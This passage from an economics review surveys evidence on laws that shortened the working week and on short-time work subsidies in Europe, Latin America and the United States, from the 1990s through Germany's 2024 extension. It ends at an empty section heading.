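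Some Portuguese firms had shortened their week by collective agreement before the law took effect. They lost neither jobs nor sales, and their output per hour rose as much as hourly pay. Asai and colleagues think that firms able to shorten the week at low cost were the most likely to agree to it. This kind of self-selection also makes the results of voluntary four-day-week trials look better. The law also applied to firms that had not agreed to a shorter week, some of which had good reasons for refusing.

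### Quebec, Chile and South Korea

Between 1997 and 2000, Quebec lowered its standard week from 44 hours to 40 in yearly steps. Unlike France and Portugal, it did not ask employers to make up the lost pay. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022), in its review of earlier research, names Quebec as the exception to the rule that monthly pay does not adjust when hours are cut. The economist Mikal Skuterud found that full-time workers' hours beyond 40 fell by about 20%, but employment did not rise.

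This is some evidence against the view that a shorter week creates jobs as long as hourly pay stays the same. But the Quebec law affected only weekly hours above 40, and a fifth of those is a small part of the province's total work. An employer who loses an hour or two a week from some workers may do without that time.

Chile cut its legal working week from 48 hours to 45 in one step in January 2005, several years after parliament passed the change. Rafael Sánchez compared workers above and below the new limit and found no significant effect on whether they lost their jobs. Like the first Portuguese study, his provides little evidence about hiring.

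In 2003, South Korea passed a law cutting the working week from 44 hours to 40 at the same pay. The law applied to the largest employers from 2004 and extended to firms with five employees by 2011. As in France, staging by size lets researchers compare large and small firms. Korea did not pair the change with a payroll tax cut, so researchers don't have to separate the effects of the two. The comparison can still mislead if large and small firms were growing at different rates for other reasons.

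A law that shortens the working week may also have little effect on the hours people work. Japan reduced its standard week in the 1990s, and Asai and colleagues report that research on the reform found only small effects on actual hours. In firms where hours dropped noticeably, employment fell slightly, but the fall could be due to chance.

### Five European reforms together

One country's result may reflect other changes there, so Batut and colleagues pooled the five cuts in standard hours that they could study in Europe between 1995 and 2007. The laws varied widely in how many people they affected.

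| Country | Cut in standard hours | Took effect | Employees affected | Help for employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 44 to 40 | 1997–98 | Over 60% | None |
| Italy | 48 to 40 | 1998 | 18% | None |
| France | 39 to 35 | 2000 | 80% | Lower payroll taxes |
| Belgium | 40 to 38 | 2002–03 | 33% | Temporary payroll tax cut for early movers |
| Slovenia | 42 to 40 | 2003 | 21% | None |

Italy's looks the largest and was among the mildest, since most Italian collective agreements had set shorter hours years before.

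Within each country, the study compares industries where many people worked more than the new limit with industries where few did. Hours per worker fell by about 1.3% more in the exposed industries. Employment there fell by 2.6%, whereas it should have risen by about 1.3% if other people had taken over those hours. The drop is not statistically significant, with a 95% range from a loss of about 6% to a gain of 0.7%. That range excludes full work-sharing but includes a sizeable loss of jobs. Hourly pay rose by about as much as hours fell, though this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

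The method measures only the difference between more and less exposed industries, so it misses any effect that reached the whole economy. For instance, if a shorter week made people in exposed industries spend or save differently, that would affect both groups of industries.

| Reform and study | Who was compared | Hours and pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Gubian and colleagues | Firms on 35 hours and similar firms on 39 | Hours down 7% to 10%; monthly pay mostly kept | Up 3% to 7% in firms that switched; about 350,000 in all |
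| France: Estevão and Sá | Employees of large and small firms | Large firms had to switch two years earlier | No change in total; more turnover |
| France: Chemin and Wasmer | Alsace-Moselle and the rest of France | Smaller cut in Alsace-Moselle | No significant difference |
| France, whole package: Carry and colleagues | Firms above and below 20 employees | About 2 hours less; hourly pay up 4% for full-time staff | No change |
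| France, without tax cuts: Carry and colleagues | The same firms, by exposure to each part | Total hours down 9.5% | Down 4% |
| Portugal: Raposo and van Ours | Affected and unaffected workers | Hourly pay up; monthly pay about constant | No extra job loss |
| Portugal: Asai and colleagues | Affected and unaffected firms | 2.4 hours less; hourly pay up 6.1% | Down 2% |
| Quebec: Skuterud | More and less affected workers and industries | Hours beyond 40 down 20%; weekly pay not protected | No gain |
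| Chile: Sánchez | Workers above and below the new limit | Standard week 3 hours shorter | No effect on job loss |
| Five reforms: Batut and colleagues | More and less exposed industries | Hours down 1.3%; hourly pay up 1.5%, not significant | Down 2.6%, not significant |

### Who paid for the shorter week

Outside Quebec, workers mostly kept their monthly pay when the week got shorter. Unions defended it, as they had in the 1980s, and Portuguese law also protected it. Hourly pay therefore rose, and different people bore the cost in each country.

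French workers later bore some of the cost of the shorter week. Half of those who switched in 2000 had agreements that froze or held back pay, typically for about two years, and the share was three quarters among the early subsidised firms. Askenazy cites an estimate that pay in 35-hour firms grew by one percentage point less than in similar firms, which offset only a small part of the 11% increase in hourly pay. Workers who had relied on overtime in busy months could lose more, up to 30% of their monthly pay, when their hours were scheduled over the whole year.

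A large majority of employees also felt that their work had become more intense, especially women in unskilled jobs. Even so, half of the employees in one large survey said that the shorter week had improved their lives, while a seventh said it had made things worse. Managers, who usually took the reduction as extra days off, benefited most.

France's tax cuts would have cost taxpayers €16 billion in 2006 if every firm had switched, or about 1% of national income and some €30,000 a year for each job created. Official estimates of the net cost in 2002, after subtracting saved benefits and extra tax revenue, range from €200 million to €1.5 billion. These estimates assume that the jobs would not have existed otherwise, which is disputed.

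Firms mostly lost output. In France, their value added (sales minus bought-in materials and services) fell by 1%. About 30% of that loss came out of profits and 70% out of the total pay of lower-skilled staff, mainly because firms employed fewer of them. Portuguese firms had no tax relief and could not recover the money through slower raises, since hourly pay was still about 6% higher in 2000. They sold less and left vacancies unfilled.

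These losses seem to conflict with Gomes's finding that national output did not fall after such laws, but both findings could be right. When an affected firm loses sales, an unaffected competitor may pick them up, so national output hardly changes.

### Why a null result matters

Supporters of these laws expected them to create hundreds of thousands of jobs, while opponents expected higher labour costs to destroy jobs. Most estimates of the effect on employment range from no change to a loss of a few per cent. A country can apparently shorten its working week by an hour or two without mass unemployment, though Portugal's estimated 2% fall in employment would be a real loss to the people who were not hired.

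These results are worse for work-sharing, because if hours per worker fall by 5% and employment stays the same, the unemployed gain no jobs. Instead, either output per hour rises or total output falls. The main exception is the official French estimate, which found that employment rose, but in that case the state paid firms to hire.

But these laws also cut hours that employers still wanted. The French economy was growing by almost 4% a year when the 35-hour week came in, and Portugal and Quebec were growing too. None of these national reforms tested a shorter week in firms that were already planning dismissals, as Volkswagen was in 1993. In such firms, a shorter week succeeds if it keeps people in their jobs, even if nobody new is hired.

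### The laws of the 2020s

Latin America has replaced Europe as the place where legislatures cut the working week. Colombia, Chile and Mexico have all passed reductions without cutting pay and are phasing them in over several years. Carry and colleagues list none of the three as offering employers a payroll tax cut.

| Country | Cut in standard hours | Steps | Rise in hourly pay if weekly pay is kept |
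|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia (law of 2021) | 48 to 42 | 47 in July 2023, 46 in 2024, 44 in 2025, 42 in July 2026 | 14.3% |
| Chile (law of 2023) | 45 to 40 | 44 in April 2024, 42 in April 2026, 40 in April 2028 | 12.5% |
| Mexico (reform of 2026) | 48 to 40 | Two hours each January from 2027 to 2030 | 20% |
| Spain (bill rejected in 2025) | 40 to 37.5 | None | 6.7% |

Mexico's cut is as large as France's in 1936, but it comes in four steps. Each step raises hourly pay by 4% to 5%, which an employer who would have given a raise of that size anyway can offset by keeping monthly pay flat for a year. Workers would then get more free time instead of a raise, much as Dutch workers did after 1982. This offset isn't automatic. In Portugal, inflation was a little above 2% a year, and employers still had not recovered the increase in hourly pay by 2000.

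Spain's government wanted to cut the working week from 40 hours to 37.5 without a loss of pay. It had no majority of its own, and the lower house rejected the bill by 178 votes to 170 on 10 September 2025. Carry and colleagues note that the bill, unlike the French and Belgian laws, came without a policy to offset employers' costs. Brazil was still debating a reduction in working hours in July 2026.

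It is too early to say how the new laws have affected jobs. Colombia reached 42 hours only in July 2026, Chile has one more cut to make, and Mexico's first cut takes effect in January 2027. The first useful evidence will probably come from Colombia, where the week is now six hours shorter than in 2021, a larger cut than France or Portugal made.

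## Short-time work in the financial crisis and the pandemic, 2008 to 2022

The laws that shortened the working week took away hours that employers still wanted. In the winter of 2008–09, German exporters had more labour than they needed because world trade had collapsed. Value added in German manufacturing fell by 23% between the end of 2007 and early 2009, a steeper drop than after reunification. Based on earlier recessions, Germany should have lost about 4% of its jobs, but it lost almost none.

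### Germany in 2009

Burda and Hunt (2011), in *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?*, compare the German and American recessions:

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Down 6.6% | Down 4.1% |
| People in work | Down 0.5% | Down 5.6% |
| Total hours worked | Down 3.4% | Down 7.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 7.4% to 7.9%, then falling | 4.5% to 10.0% |

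The result was also unusual for Germany. In the 1973–75 recession, output fell by only 2.4%, but employment fell by 4.3%. The business press gave much of the credit for the result in the financial crisis to Kurzarbeit, which the government had just expanded. Firms could now claim for 24 months instead of 6, under certain conditions the state paid half of the social contributions for hours not worked, and the employment agency advertised the scheme in newspapers. When the pandemic hit in 2020, European governments turned first to short-time work.

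Burda and Hunt give short-time work a smaller role. They estimated how employment related to output and labour costs from 1970 to 2003, and used the result to predict that employment would fall by about 4.2% in 2008–09. The predicted fall was about 3.9 points larger than the actual one, and this was the gap left to explain.

The largest piece they could measure goes back to the boom of 2005–07. Employers should have increased employment by 5.5% in those years but added only 3.9%, partly because they doubted that the boom would last. They therefore had 1.6% fewer workers to dismiss when it ended, which accounts for 41% of the missing losses. Slow wage growth may account for another 20%. If labour costs had kept rising by 1.12% a year, as in the late 1990s, and the elasticity of labour demand was 0.7, employment would have been 0.8% lower. (With Burda and Hunt's own estimate of the elasticity,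 0.5, the share drops to about 14%.)

They could not quantify the causes of the remaining 40%, but they think working-time accounts were important. These accounts record extra hours that the employer owes back as time off, and by 2005 nearly half of German workers had one. Suppose a woman who earns €20 an hour has 30 hours in her account when orders fall. If the firm dismisses her, it owes her those hours with the overtime premium, or €750 at a premium of 25%. If it keeps her, it can give her 30 hours off at normal pay, which costs €600. By the time the account is empty, the recovery may be close enough that dismissing her no longer makes sense.

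Short-time work was still the biggest source of the fall in German working hours in 2009. The average German worked 41.3 fewer hours than in 2008, and short-time work accounted for 13.4 of those hours, or 32%. A shorter standard week accounted for about a quarter of the fall. Less overtime, smaller balances in working-time accounts and more part-time work each contributed 17% to 19%. The hours lost to short-time work equalled about 400,000 full-time jobs, or 1% of employment.

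But firms cut hours about as sharply in 1973–75, with similar use of Kurzarbeit, and still dismissed people. Short-time work therefore can't explain why 2009 was different, though it may have saved jobs in both recessions. *Job retention schemes in perspective* cites estimates that it saved 300,000 to 400,000 jobs in Germany in 2009. These estimates look high because the hours cut under the scheme were equivalent to 400,000 full-time jobs, so nearly all of those cuts would have had to be dismissals otherwise.

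German firms also kept unsubsidised workers they didn't currently need, because they expected demand to return. Economists call this labour hoarding. Output per hour fell by 4%, whereas it had risen in each of the previous four recessions, and this drop accounted for more than half of the fall in output. German exporters could afford to hoard labour because most had entered the crisis in good financial condition and their foreign customers soon came back.

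This division of the credit depends on the statistical model. Burda and Hunt also tried a model that predicted only a modest fall in employment, which would leave much less to explain. They reject it because it fits the data poorly.

### Why subsidise labour hoarding?

A firm should be willing to keep a trained worker without a subsidy if keeping her costs less than replacing her, but it will dismiss her if it is short of cash and can't borrow. Suppose it costs €6,000 to keep a machinist through a slump and €10,000 to replace her afterwards. Keeping her saves the firm €4,000, but the firm has to find the €6,000 first.

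A worker facing dismissal might accept a temporary pay cut to keep her job, but wage contracts often rule it out, and she can't be sure that the firm will restore her pay. Unemployment insurance also encourages dismissal, because the firm passes part of the cost of her idleness to the insurance fund. A subsidy for hours not worked can correct both problems. However, a firm with enough cash and only a small drop in orders would have kept her anyway, and it may cut her hours to claim the subsidy.

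It is hard to find out which kind of firm is more common, because firms in trouble are the ones that apply. In France in 2009, employment growth was 11% lower at firms on short time than at other firms, and those on short time were more likely to have closed by the end of 2010. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore make the scheme look as if it destroyed jobs. A fair test compares firms that the recession hit equally hard but that had different access to support.

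### Italy's size threshold

Italy's rules made such a test possible because they treated similar firms in the same narrow industry differently. The Cassa Integrazione Guadagni Straordinaria, the country's main short-time scheme in the Great Recession, replaced about 80% of lost earnings for up to 12 months and charged the firm only 3% to 4.5% of the subsidy. To use it, a firm needed more than 15 employees, had to belong to certain industries, and had to have the right social security code. These rules had hardly changed since 1970.

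Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, compared firms just above 15 employees with firms just below, in eligible and ineligible categories, before and after the recession began. Other rules that change at 15 employees, such as stricter dismissal law, apply in both categories, so comparing the categories removes their effect.

In Italy, short-time work reduced hours per employee by about 40% and raised the number of employees by about 45%, compared with what would have happened without it. Hourly wages did not change. A firm that would otherwise have kept 10 people on 40 hours would instead keep 14.5 people on 24 hours. Total hours would fall only from 400 to 348, because the jobs saved would offset most of the cut in hours per worker. The shorter-week laws offset far less of the cut in this way. Public money replaced most of the Italian workers' lost pay,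 so their employers did not need to raise hourly pay.

Output per worker fell by about as much as reported hours, and output per hour did not fall, so firms were not simply reporting false hours. The results also support the cash argument for the subsidy, since firms with less cash relative to their assets used the scheme more and saved more jobs per hour cut. According to Bocconi University, where Giupponi worked, the scheme also raised firms' chance of survival by 10%.

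When the subsidy ended, employment at the supported firms fell back to where it would have been without it, and in later years their workers did little better than people who had been laid off at the start. The scheme was meant for temporary shocks, and most firms had expected the shock of 2008 to pass, but the European debt crisis prolonged the Italian recession for years.

The mix of firms using short-time work made this worse. Firms with low output per hour were much more likely to use it, and among the least productive quarter of firms it saved almost no jobs for each hour cut. In local areas where more people were on short time, firms that could not use the scheme grew more slowly. Giupponi and Landais estimate that those firms lost only 0.03 jobs for each job saved. The effect on productivity may be larger. Each extra percentage point of workers on short time reduced average productivity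 in the area by about 2% (plausible range about 1% to 3%). Some workers apparently stayed at less productive firms when more productive ones could have hired them.

### Saved jobs and windfalls in France

French firms applied for short-time work at local labour offices, one for each of the country's 95 *départements*. Some offices were slow, and some rejected applications that they approved on a second attempt. In 2009 firms in the *départements* with the highest approval rates were about five times as likely to use short-time work as firms in those with the lowest. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* (Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, 2021) compares firms whose local industry had suffered similar falls in revenue but whose labour offices had differed in how readily they approved applications the year before.

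Across all firms, they found no significant effect of short-time work on employment in 2009. They then sorted firms into five groups by the change in hours each could expect, from a 12% fall to a 2.6% rise. In the worst-hit fifth, short-time work saved 0.6 jobs for each worker enrolled. They detected no jobs saved in the other four groups, and firms in the least affected group cut hours they would otherwise have used.

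This pattern makes the cost of a job depend on which firms one counts:

- In the worst-hit fifth, each saved job cost €2,700, or 7% of a year's labour cost.
- If one adds the subsidies paid to all the other firms, each saved job cost 45% of a year's labour cost.

The two figures imply that only about a sixth of the money went to the firms where it saved jobs.

Even at 45%, short-time work looks cheaper than a general wage subsidy. Cutting everyone's labour costs by 1% costs the state 1% of the wage bill. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment rises by 0.5%, so each new job costs two years' pay, and with an elasticity of 1 it costs one year's pay. The payroll tax cuts that accompanied the 35-hour week cost about 63% of a year's wage per job. But the margin of error around the 45% runs from 25% to 175%, so the advantage is likely but not certain.

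French employers claimed these windfalls even though they had to pay part of the benefit. A worker earning €15 an hour received 60% of that, or €9, for each hour not worked. A small firm got back a flat €3.84 and paid the other €5.16 itself, which was still far less than paying €15 for an hour in which the worker had nothing to do.

The effect on the worst-hit firms lasted longer in France than in Italy. At the end of 2011, those that had used short-time work were still larger than they would have been without it, and the finances of firms that had used the scheme had recovered to their earlier level. The study stops there because France then entered another slump and changed its rules.

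The pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the effects. In the worst-hit group, a subsidy worth 1% of payroll appears to raise employment by 20%, which is hard to believe even if firms also save the wages for hours not worked. An earlier version of the study, summarised in VoxEU's *When short-time work works*, put the average across all firms at 0.2 jobs per enrolled worker and found that short-time work helped the worst-hit firms survive. The later version does not find an effect on survival. Banque de France (2019) puts the total number of jobs saved in 2009–10 at 30,000, which is modest for a scheme that covered 4% of employees in 2009.

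### Switzerland, Belgium and the reasons for the differences

Swiss cantons decide on firms' applications for short-time work, and some have long been stricter than others. Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession*, used these differences to compare successful applicants with similar firms that were rejected. They found that short-time work prevented many dismissals, reduced long-term unemployment and helped firms survive. The state saved more in unemployment benefits than it spent on short-time work. Many of the saved jobs earned little profit in 2009 but became profitable again once the recession ended.

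The result in Belgium was less encouraging. Bermúdez-Barrezueta, Cockx and Bijnens (2025), in *The Impact of Short-Time Work during the Great Recession*, used a rule that gave some firms easier access to short-time work for reasons unrelated to their condition. The scheme clearly reduced hours per worker, but the average firm that used it had no statistically significant gain in jobs. Only small manufacturers, the firms most likely to run out of cash, had such a gain.

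The Belgian and French averages are similar, and both obscure a group of firms that the scheme did help. In France these were the firms with the biggest losses, and in Belgium and Italy the evidence suggests they were firms short of cash. A country's average therefore depends heavily on how many other firms its scheme admits. Belgium had the highest take-up in Europe during the Great Recession. *The Belgian Short-Time Work Scheme* (2026), a report for the country's science policy office, BELSPO, puts it at 5.6% of employees. At that scale, the scheme probably included many firms that would not have dismissed anyone. In Switzerland, by contrast, officials turned some applicants away.

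The length of the slump explains much of the rest. Swiss jobs became profitable again within a few years, whereas many Italian ones never did. The Italian study also covers mostly firms with 5 to 25 employees. These firms are more likely to be short of cash than the large exporters that dominated German short-time work in 2009, so the study's 45% gain would probably not carry over to those exporters.

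### Insuring jobs or insuring workers

In a recession, a government can spend an extra euro on short-time work, which pays people who still have an employer, or on unemployment insurance, which pays people who have lost one. *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs During Recessions?* (Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre, 2022) compares what that euro costs and whom it helps in each case.

Benefits change people's behaviour, so paying out one euro usually costs the state more than one euro. More generous unemployment benefits lead people to search less and stay unemployed longer, so each extra euro paid costs between 1.50 and 2.50 euros in total. For short-time work, the figure was about 1.40 euros in Italy, and in Switzerland the state saved more than it spent. Short-time work costs the state less mainly because people who keep their jobs don't draw unemployment benefit.

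Firms also seem to give little weight to the size of the benefit when choosing whom to put on short time. The Italian short-time benefit jumps by 12% at one wage level, but workers just above that level were no more likely to be on short time than workers just below. Unemployment benefits had a much stronger effect. Italians laid off after their fiftieth birthday could draw them for 12 months instead of 8, and did so for an average of 31 weeks, compared with 23 for those laid off just before.

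A euro spent on unemployment insurance may still do more good than a euro spent on short-time work, because it goes to people who need it more. Someone who loses her job loses more income, and for longer, than someone on short time. In Germany during the pandemic, short-time workers tended to have higher incomes and other means of coping, while unemployment insurance mostly supported younger and less educated people.

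Giupponi and colleagues therefore want both, for different shocks. When demand falls sharply and then returns, short-time work avoids the cost of dismissing people and hiring them again. When demand doesn't return, short-time work only delays dismissal, and workers don't look for other jobs in the meantime. After short time in the Great Recession, German workers' total income, including benefits, had recovered within three years, while Italian workers' income was still 30% lower. The later German evidence, which shows career losses for short-time workers after reunification but almost none after 2008–09, fits the same explanation.

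A government has to choose before it knows which kind of shock it faces. Italy's choice was reasonable in 2009 but looked poor by 2012. Unemployment insurance is safer in this respect because it supports people whether or not their old jobs come back. Short-time work needs a point at which the state stops assuming those jobs will return.

Temporary layoffs, loans and wage subsidies could also preserve jobs. American employers often lay people off temporarily and recall them later, and unemployment insurance pays them in the meantime. But nobody can hold an employer to a promised recall, whereas a short-time scheme can forbid dismissals as a condition of support. A loan directly addresses a firm's shortage of cash, but it may take longer to arrive. Unlike a wage subsidy, short-time work requires a firm to cut its workers' hours, which a busy firm won't want to do.

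### The pandemic

In April 2020 about 15% of employees in Germany, 31% in Italy and 35% in France were on short-time work. The shares had been 4% or 5% in the Great Recession. By May employers across the European Union had applied for support for 42 million workers, or 27% of the workforce. Eight member states that had no scheme created one, and most of the others raised benefits and charged employers less.

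A temporary European Union programme called SURE provided €98.4 billion to help pay for short-time work and covered about 31.5 million people in 2020. The total cost was higher because SURE supported only 19 of the 27 member states.

Estimates of how many jobs the money saved differ widely. SURE's final evaluation estimated that between 1.03 and 1.66 million jobs were saved in its member states in 2020, or about one for every 19 to 31 people covered. Another estimate, for the whole EU, is that the jobs saved were equivalent to 13.3% of employment, which would mean that about half of the workers in the May applications would otherwise have lost their jobs. Giupponi and colleagues compared countries and found that each additional worker on short time was associated with 0.27 fewer people out of work. This lies between the two estimates, but countries that relied on short-time work also differed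 in other ways, such as how strictly they regulated dismissals.

Germany made its scheme almost free for employers. Firms could qualify with 10% of their staff on reduced hours, down from a third. The state paid all the social contributions for missing hours until the end of 2021, as it had in East Germany in 1990. Workers who had lost at least half their hours received 70% of their lost net pay from the fourth month and 80% from the seventh, with more for parents. At the peak, six million people were on short time, and they had lost about half their hours on average.

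Kagerl (2024), in *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work*, used new official records of every German workplace and found that about a third claimed short-time work in 2020. Among similar workplaces in the same industry and region, those that paid unusually low wages for the kind of staff they employed were more likely to claim. The gap between the top and bottom tenths on this pay measure was about ten percentage points. Workplaces with low sales per worker also claimed more. Kagerl found no such pattern in 2009, when the crisis mainly hit large exporters. In Germany, at least, the pandemic did not strike good and bad firms alike. Giupponi and Landais had expected that it would, which would have made the Italian problem of propping up weak firms less likely.

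In an April 2021 survey, 85% of employers agreed that short-time work was useful for keeping people who would be hard to replace, and 75% agreed that it eased their cash problems. Labour hoarding evidently mattered to them at least as much as survival. Firms have good reason to keep workers who are hard to replace, but those with enough cash to do so don't need public money for it.

Kagerl then compared workplaces on short time with similar ones that were not. Employment at the workplaces on short time was 3% to 4% higher during the year of support. The gain quickly disappeared after the support ended, mostly because more workers quit. Kagerl suggests that workers may take short time as a sign that their employer is in trouble. If they left for better jobs, the lost gain is less worrying than it was in Italy, because the scheme had kept them employed while few firms were hiring.

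### How large were the windfalls?

Kagerl calculates that short-time work supported 8.75 million German jobs in 2020 and saved up to 500,000 of them. On those figures, about 94% of the supported jobs would have survived anyway. But many of the 8.75 million workers lost only some of their hours, for part of the year, so the scheme paid for missing hours equivalent to 3.7 million jobs. Measured against that total, the share that would have survived anyway falls to about 86%.

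By contrast, Austria's official evaluation, *Evaluation of COVID-19 Short-time Work* (Angel, Böhs and colleagues, 2025), concluded that one third of the jobs subsidised between March 2020 and June 2022 would have survived without the scheme. It also found that people who kept their jobs through short-time work did better in the labour market afterwards than similar people who had become unemployed.

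Two neighbouring countries with similar schemes probably did not differ this much. Kagerl's method may undercount the jobs saved. If the workplaces that claimed had lost more business than the matched workplaces that didn't, they would have cut more jobs without support than the comparison assumes. Yearly figures can also miss a job that a hotel would have cut in April and filled again in August. The Austrian figure, however, implies that employers would have ended two thirds of the subsidised jobs without the scheme, which seems high given that it also covered short and partial losses of work. The true share of subsidised jobs saved by a pandemic scheme probably lies between the two estimates.

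By the end of June 2020 the French labour ministry had examined 3,000 applications and suspected fraud in 850, often because people were working from home while officially on short time. But most windfalls break no rule, so inspectors can't detect them.

Better rules could reduce them. Cahuc and colleagues suggest paying only for hours lost beyond a substantial minimum, because someone who loses two hours a week is rarely about to lose her job. They also recommend experience rating, under which firms that use the scheme pay higher contributions later. Charging firms at once would discourage those short of cash, which have the most to gain. A firm that expects to recover can afford to pay later, and the later charge still gives firms that would have kept their staff anyway less reason to claim.

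### Short-time compensation in the United States

The United States also has short-time work, called short-time compensation. About 25 states were running schemes when the pandemic began or soon after, but their use did not surge in 2020 as it did in Europe. Instead, the share of working-age Americans on unemployment insurance rose from about 2% to 12% in April, while in the four largest European economies more than 16% of working-age people were on short time. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until July. *Job retention schemes in perspective* notes that the resulting gap in unemployment between the United States and Europe was large at first but closed in the medium term.

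The scheme's rules may help explain the low take-up, though we can't tell from them how much each one mattered. Roughly half the states had no active scheme, and the rest covered only cuts of 10% to 60% of the working week, so a restaurant that had to close completely could not use it. American employers can also dismiss people cheaply and recall them later, so they gain less from applying for permission to shorten hours. Where firms do use the scheme, it seems to work much as it does in France. Marlon Tracey and Solomon Polachek found that it reduced layoffs at firms sensitive to the business cycle and had no effect at others.

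Administration probably matters as well. German employers pay out the benefit themselves, so workers don't wait for an official to process their claims. Countries with no scheme can build one quickly, as Britain and Hungary did in 2020. But a law alone doesn't ensure that firms can use the scheme. Every French *département* applied the same national rules in 2009, yet firms were far less likely to get short-time work where the local office was slow.

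## Long subsidies and industrial decline in Germany, 2012 to 2026

Most studies of short-time work in the financial crisis compared firms that could use it with firms that could not. When an industry shrinks for years, a government also has to decide how long to keep paying the subsidy. Germany usually responds to a downturn by extending the maximum duration of short-time work, whereas the United States extends unemployment benefits. In December 2024 the German government doubled the limit from 12 months to 24. Manufacturers are now the main users, and many may never get their old orders back. The best evidence on the effect of the extra months comes from an earlier doubling that firms did not expect.

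### Twelve months instead of six

In 2012 firms could normally draw support for short-time work for up to six months. The euro crisis slowed the economy that autumn, but the labour minister, Ursula von der Leyen, was still publicly rejecting any change on 25 November. On 7 December she announced that firms could draw support for 12 months, though only those still receiving it could use the extra time. A firm that had started short-time work in May had used up its six months by the end of October and had to wait at least three months before starting again. A firm that had started in July was in its last month and could now continue until the following June.

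Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Time Work Extensions*, used this accident of timing to measure the effect of a longer duration. They linked official records of short-time payments to social security data on workers' jobs and pay, and estimated whether outcomes jumped between firms that started short-time work shortly before June 2012 and firms that started shortly after. They excluded firms that started in June, because only some of them qualified, and used firms that started in 2011 to remove seasonal patterns. Firms on either side of the cutoff were similar in size, pay and the share in manufacturing, as expected if nobody had foreseen the change.

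A year after short-time work began, workers at firms with the longer limit were 0.3 percentage points less likely to be out of work (standard error 1 point) and 2.8 points more likely to still be at the same firm (standard error 3 points). Neither difference is statistically significant. If the extension did keep some people at their old firm, most of them would probably have been working for another employer without it.

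Brinkmann and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the effect on overall employment a precisely estimated zero. The standard error is 1 percentage point, so the extension could plausibly have kept about two in every hundred workers in work. The estimate is also an average over all the firms that qualified, including those that stopped within six months and never used the extra time. The effect could have been larger among firms that did use it.

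The extension had a clearer effect on pay. Over four years, wages grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more for people who had been at firms with the longer limit. That is about half the average wage growth at all the firms that started short-time work in 2012, which was about 11% over the same period. Firms with only six months of support seem to have saved money mainly by giving smaller raises. In at least three quarters of all the firms, average pay did not fall during the first year.

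### How lower pay can replace a subsidy

Brinkmann and colleagues explain these results with a model of a firm that employs one worker for three periods. Her productivity falls in the first period, may stay low in the second and recovers by the third. Some firms can receive support in both bad periods and others only in the first. The firm and the worker can agree on a lower wage only if both prefer this to ending the job. They lower it only as much as the firm needs to be willing to keep her.

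Suppose a slump lasts 12 months and a toolmaker will be worth €6,000 to the firm once it ends. Keeping him costs the firm €300 a month with the subsidy and €800 a month without it.

- With 12 months of support, keeping him costs €3,600. The firm keeps him at his old wage.
- With 6 months of support, keeping him costs €6,600, which is €600 more than he is worth. If he gives up €50 a month for a year, the firm breaks even and he still has his job.

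The extra six months cost the state €3,000, but the toolmaker keeps his job either way. He gains €600 in pay and the firm gains €2,400. Brinkmann and colleagues call the extension a wage subsidy because it pays part of the cost of a job that would have survived without it.

If a contract forbids the pay cut, the extension does save the toolmaker's job. With only six months of support, the firm dismisses him at the start of the slump because it expects to spend more on keeping him than he will be worth, even though both would be better off if he stayed at slightly lower pay. When all firms in the model can lower wages, the longer limit raises employment by about 1 percentage point. When, in each period, 5% of firms cannot lower wages, the gain is close to 10 points. These figures are illustrations, since the researchers did not fit the model to German data, but they show that even a little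 wage rigidity can make the employment gain much larger.

This may explain why the Italian evaluation of 2008–09 found that short-time work saved many jobs and left hourly wages unchanged. Germany lets individual firms and their works councils negotiate much more than Italy does. An Italian employer who cannot reach a local deal on pay must use the subsidy or dismiss workers. The results may also differ because the Italian study measured the effect of having short-time work at all, while the German study measured the effect of a second six months. In any country, the first months could save more jobs than later ones, because many firms will have recovered or found other ways to cut costs by the later months.

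Differences within Germany support the view that wages played a role. Brinkmann and colleagues estimated the effects separately for 24 groups of firms, sorted by industry, region and size. In groups where firms without the extension held wages down more, they also kept more of their staff. Wages 10% lower were associated with employment 8.6% higher. The effect on wages was also larger in areas with high unemployment, where workers had fewer alternatives to accepting lower pay. Firms with plenty of cash held wages down less, and firms likely to have a works council kept more of their staff with or without the extension.

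The longer limit may have saved jobs at some small firms. The main results cover firms with more than five full-time employees and published accounts. Among the remaining firms, most of them smaller, the longer limit was more likely to raise employment and did not raise wages.

The size of the wage effect is harder to explain. The childless worker in the earlier example, who earns €3,000 a month, receives €576 a month in short-time pay, so six extra months are worth €3,456. If the wage gap grew steadily to 5.9% over four years, she would earn about €4,200 more over that period. That exceeds the extra benefit, and colleagues who never went on short time would gain as well. The gap also disappears in the model after firms recover, but in the data it kept growing. The finding that firms held back raises when support was short is therefore more reliable than the figure of 5.9 points.

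### What happens when support runs out

Few firms use short-time work for as long as they are allowed to. About 6% of the firms that used it between 2009 and 2018 reached the limit, according to Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026) in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern*. Brinkmann and colleagues compared firms that reached the limit with those that stopped earlier. While on short time, both groups lost about 0.5% of their staff a month. Firms that stopped early then stabilised and made up the loss within a year, while those that reached the limit began to shrink faster.

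Firms shrank when support ended because more workers left, while hiring continued at about 1% of staff a month. Almost all of the additional leavers went straight to another employer. A worker's chance of becoming unemployed rose by less than 0.4 percentage points when support ended, with no visible jump even in the third of local labour markets with the highest unemployment.

In East Germany in 1991, by contrast, the end of the special rule led to mass dismissals. The West and East German firms of 2009 to 2018 operated while German unemployment was mostly falling and other employers were hiring. Under those conditions, long support mainly delays reallocation. If an entire region or occupation has too few vacancies, the same workers might stay unemployed when support ends. Comparing areas within Germany tests this only partly, because even the weakest areas benefited from the national recovery.

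Records from the pandemic also suggest that short-time work delays moves between employers. Within a given firm, managers were somewhat more likely to put workers on short time if their age, pay and work history suggested that they would soon leave. Those put on short time then stayed at the firm more often than expected, but their likelihood of working elsewhere was lower by a similar amount. This evidence is weaker than the comparison from 2012, because managers chose whom to put on short time and may have known things about them that are not in the records.

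### A second year for a shrinking industry

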